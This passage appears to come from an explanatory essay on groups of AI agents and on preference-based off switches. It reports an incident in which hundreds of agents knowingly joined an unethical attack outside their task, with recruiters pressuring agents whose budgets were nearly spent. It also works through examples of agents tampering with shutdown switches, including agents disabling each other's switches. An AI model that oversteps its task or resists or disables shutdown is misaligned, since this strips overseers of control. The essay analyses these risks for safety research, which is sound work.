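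Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, as we would expect if the group were maximizing its total number of passes. Suppose an agent gives up a 5% chance of passing for a trial with a 1% chance of helping 200 others to pass. The group loses 0.05 passes on average and gains 2. But the organizer appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and one recruiter argued to an agent that it had no score left to lose. Such an agent gives up very little, so its consent is weak evidence that it put the group first. The agents that volunteered while they still had a real chance of passing are better evidence.

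Judged by coherence, the group's main projects fit a single goal fairly well, but the duplicated work and the conflicts don't. As with markets, we would also need to know which opportunities the group turned down.

The evidence of adaptation is stronger. On 11 July, after one agent found a promising approach and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period soon took part, a faster change of direction than any chief executive could achieve in a company of that size.

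It is less clear what the group was adapting *for*. In their written reasoning, the agents said they thought the attack would help the board's work on passing the test and that they were generally inclined to help their peers. Kenton and colleagues' method suggests a way to separate these motives. If OpenAI had guaranteed every agent a pass, a group that acted for scores would have lost interest, while agents who simply liked to help might have continued as long as anyone asked.

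By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Work on the attack then fell sharply. The group may have depended on its coordinators, or the remaining agents may have sensibly moved on because the attack had not produced what they were looking for. In a footnote to the full report, Wijk and colleagues say they don't know why so many runs stopped at once. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they had to rely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

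### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The group reached some results that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Tomašev and colleagues had predicted something like this on a larger scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do every task people routinely do, but they argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general abilities. One agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth write the report, so that the group could do a job that none of its members could do alone.

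They warn that such a group might cause harm that nobody could predict by testing its members. Suppose a company lets each of its AI agents spend up to $1,000 without approval. If a hundred agents notice that the same spare part is running low and each orders $1,000 worth, the company has spent $100,000 even though every agent obeyed the rule. It would also be hard to say which agent was to blame.

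The July attack is a less clear example of safe parts making an unsafe whole. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. A good enough test of a single agent might have revealed that willingness, but it could not have shown how much 700 agents could do together, or how quickly the others would take up one agent's discovery.

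Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection, including testing individual agents and controlling the market in which they deal with one another. They would separate this market from the open internet and from real financial systems, have people check an agent's output before it affects anything outside, and design the market's incentives so that agents bear the consequences of what they do. The incentives need care because agents might ignore a harm that falls on everyone, as the mushroom traders ignored the harm from the lorries. A market designer can charge agents for such a harm only after someone has noticed it.

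Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a patchwork AGI in groups that regularly solve a wide range of problems their members can't solve alone, and in clusters of agents that keep working closely together. The first sign measures capability, and a highly capable group, such as a market, may have no goal of its own. The second could miss a group whose goal lasts only a few days. The message board began on the evening of 8 July, and activity on it had fallen steeply by the end of 13 July, so an inspection of the agents a week earlier would have found no group.

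### Preferences with gaps as an off switch

People need to be able to switch off a group or a single agent that starts to do harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely switch off, that neither blocks the switch nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. Thornley proved in 2024 that this is difficult. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he made six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and will cause its shutdown if it thinks it would do better switched off.

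His own proposal is to build agents with a gap in their preferences. Such an agent has preferences between outcomes in which it stops running at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it stops at different times.

Suppose an AI agent makes deliveries, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off at noon instead of at night. It makes 10 deliveries if it stops at noon and 20 if it stops at night. Tampering with the switch would reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 5%, but would take enough time that the agent makes one fewer delivery in either case. An agent that maximizes average deliveries would tamper, because this raises its average from 15 to 18.5. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time. Tampering would give it 9 deliveries instead of 10 by noon, or 19 instead of 20 by night, so it leaves the switch alone. It also has a reason to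 work hard, because it prefers 20 deliveries by night to 19.

The proposal assumes that tampering always has some downside for the agent. It also requires a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference, because an agent indifferent between 10 deliveries by noon and 20 by night would prefer 21 by night to 10 by noon, and might then tamper with the switch to get the 21.

Varied behaviour doesn't establish that a model has such a gap. Hägele and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time they asked it the same question about being disconnected. To distinguish a gap from inconsistency, a tester would have to check that the agent reliably prefers more deliveries when the shutdown time is fixed, and that one extra delivery doesn't make it favour a later shutdown.

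Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts suggests that these gaps might not last. We can describe Thornley's agent as a committee in which one member always prefers to stop at noon and the other at night, though both prefer more deliveries when the stopping time is the same. The committee's preferences among "noon with 9 deliveries", "noon with 10" and "night with 19" match John and David's preferences among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, respectively. Suppose the committee starts with an equal chance of "noon with 9" and "night with 19", and receives the same pattern of offers as John and David. The committee members' contract would replace some of the noon outcomes with 9 deliveries with noon outcomes with 10, and leave the overall chance of a noon shutdown at 50%.

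Thornley's way of comparing outcomes favours this, because average deliveries by noon rise from 9 to 9.4 and deliveries by night stay at 19. But if the coin in the contract lands heads, the committee ends up preferring a night shutdown with 19 deliveries to a noon shutdown with 9, which gives it a reason to stop its owner from switching it off on a bad morning. The overall chance of a noon shutdown stays the same only if offers arrive as often as the committee expected.

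Whether this would happen depends on how engineers build the agent. In a single trained model, the two committee members may be only a way of describing its preferences, like the two rankings of the diner who had never compared pepperoni with mushrooms, in which case there are no separate parties to negotiate. Petersen's reply to Wentworth, that such an agent has no positive reason to bind itself, also applies. But as Thornley granted, the agent may have no reason to refuse either, so training or chance could still fill the gaps in its preferences. If engineers instead build the committee from two actual programs, each with a veto, both programs have something to gain from a contract, and the engineers would have to prevent them from making one.

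A team raises a further difficulty even if none of its members ever fills a gap. Suppose two of Thornley's agents work for the same shop. Each cares about the shop's total deliveries but has no preference about when it stops running. Whenever the first agent stops, the shop makes 10 more deliveries if the second runs until night. The first therefore has a reason to give up one delivery to disable the second's switch, and the second has the same reason to disable the first's. The designers could avoid this by applying the gap to the time when the whole team stops. But they would first have to decide which agents belong to the team, and on the message board the membership changed from hour to hour.
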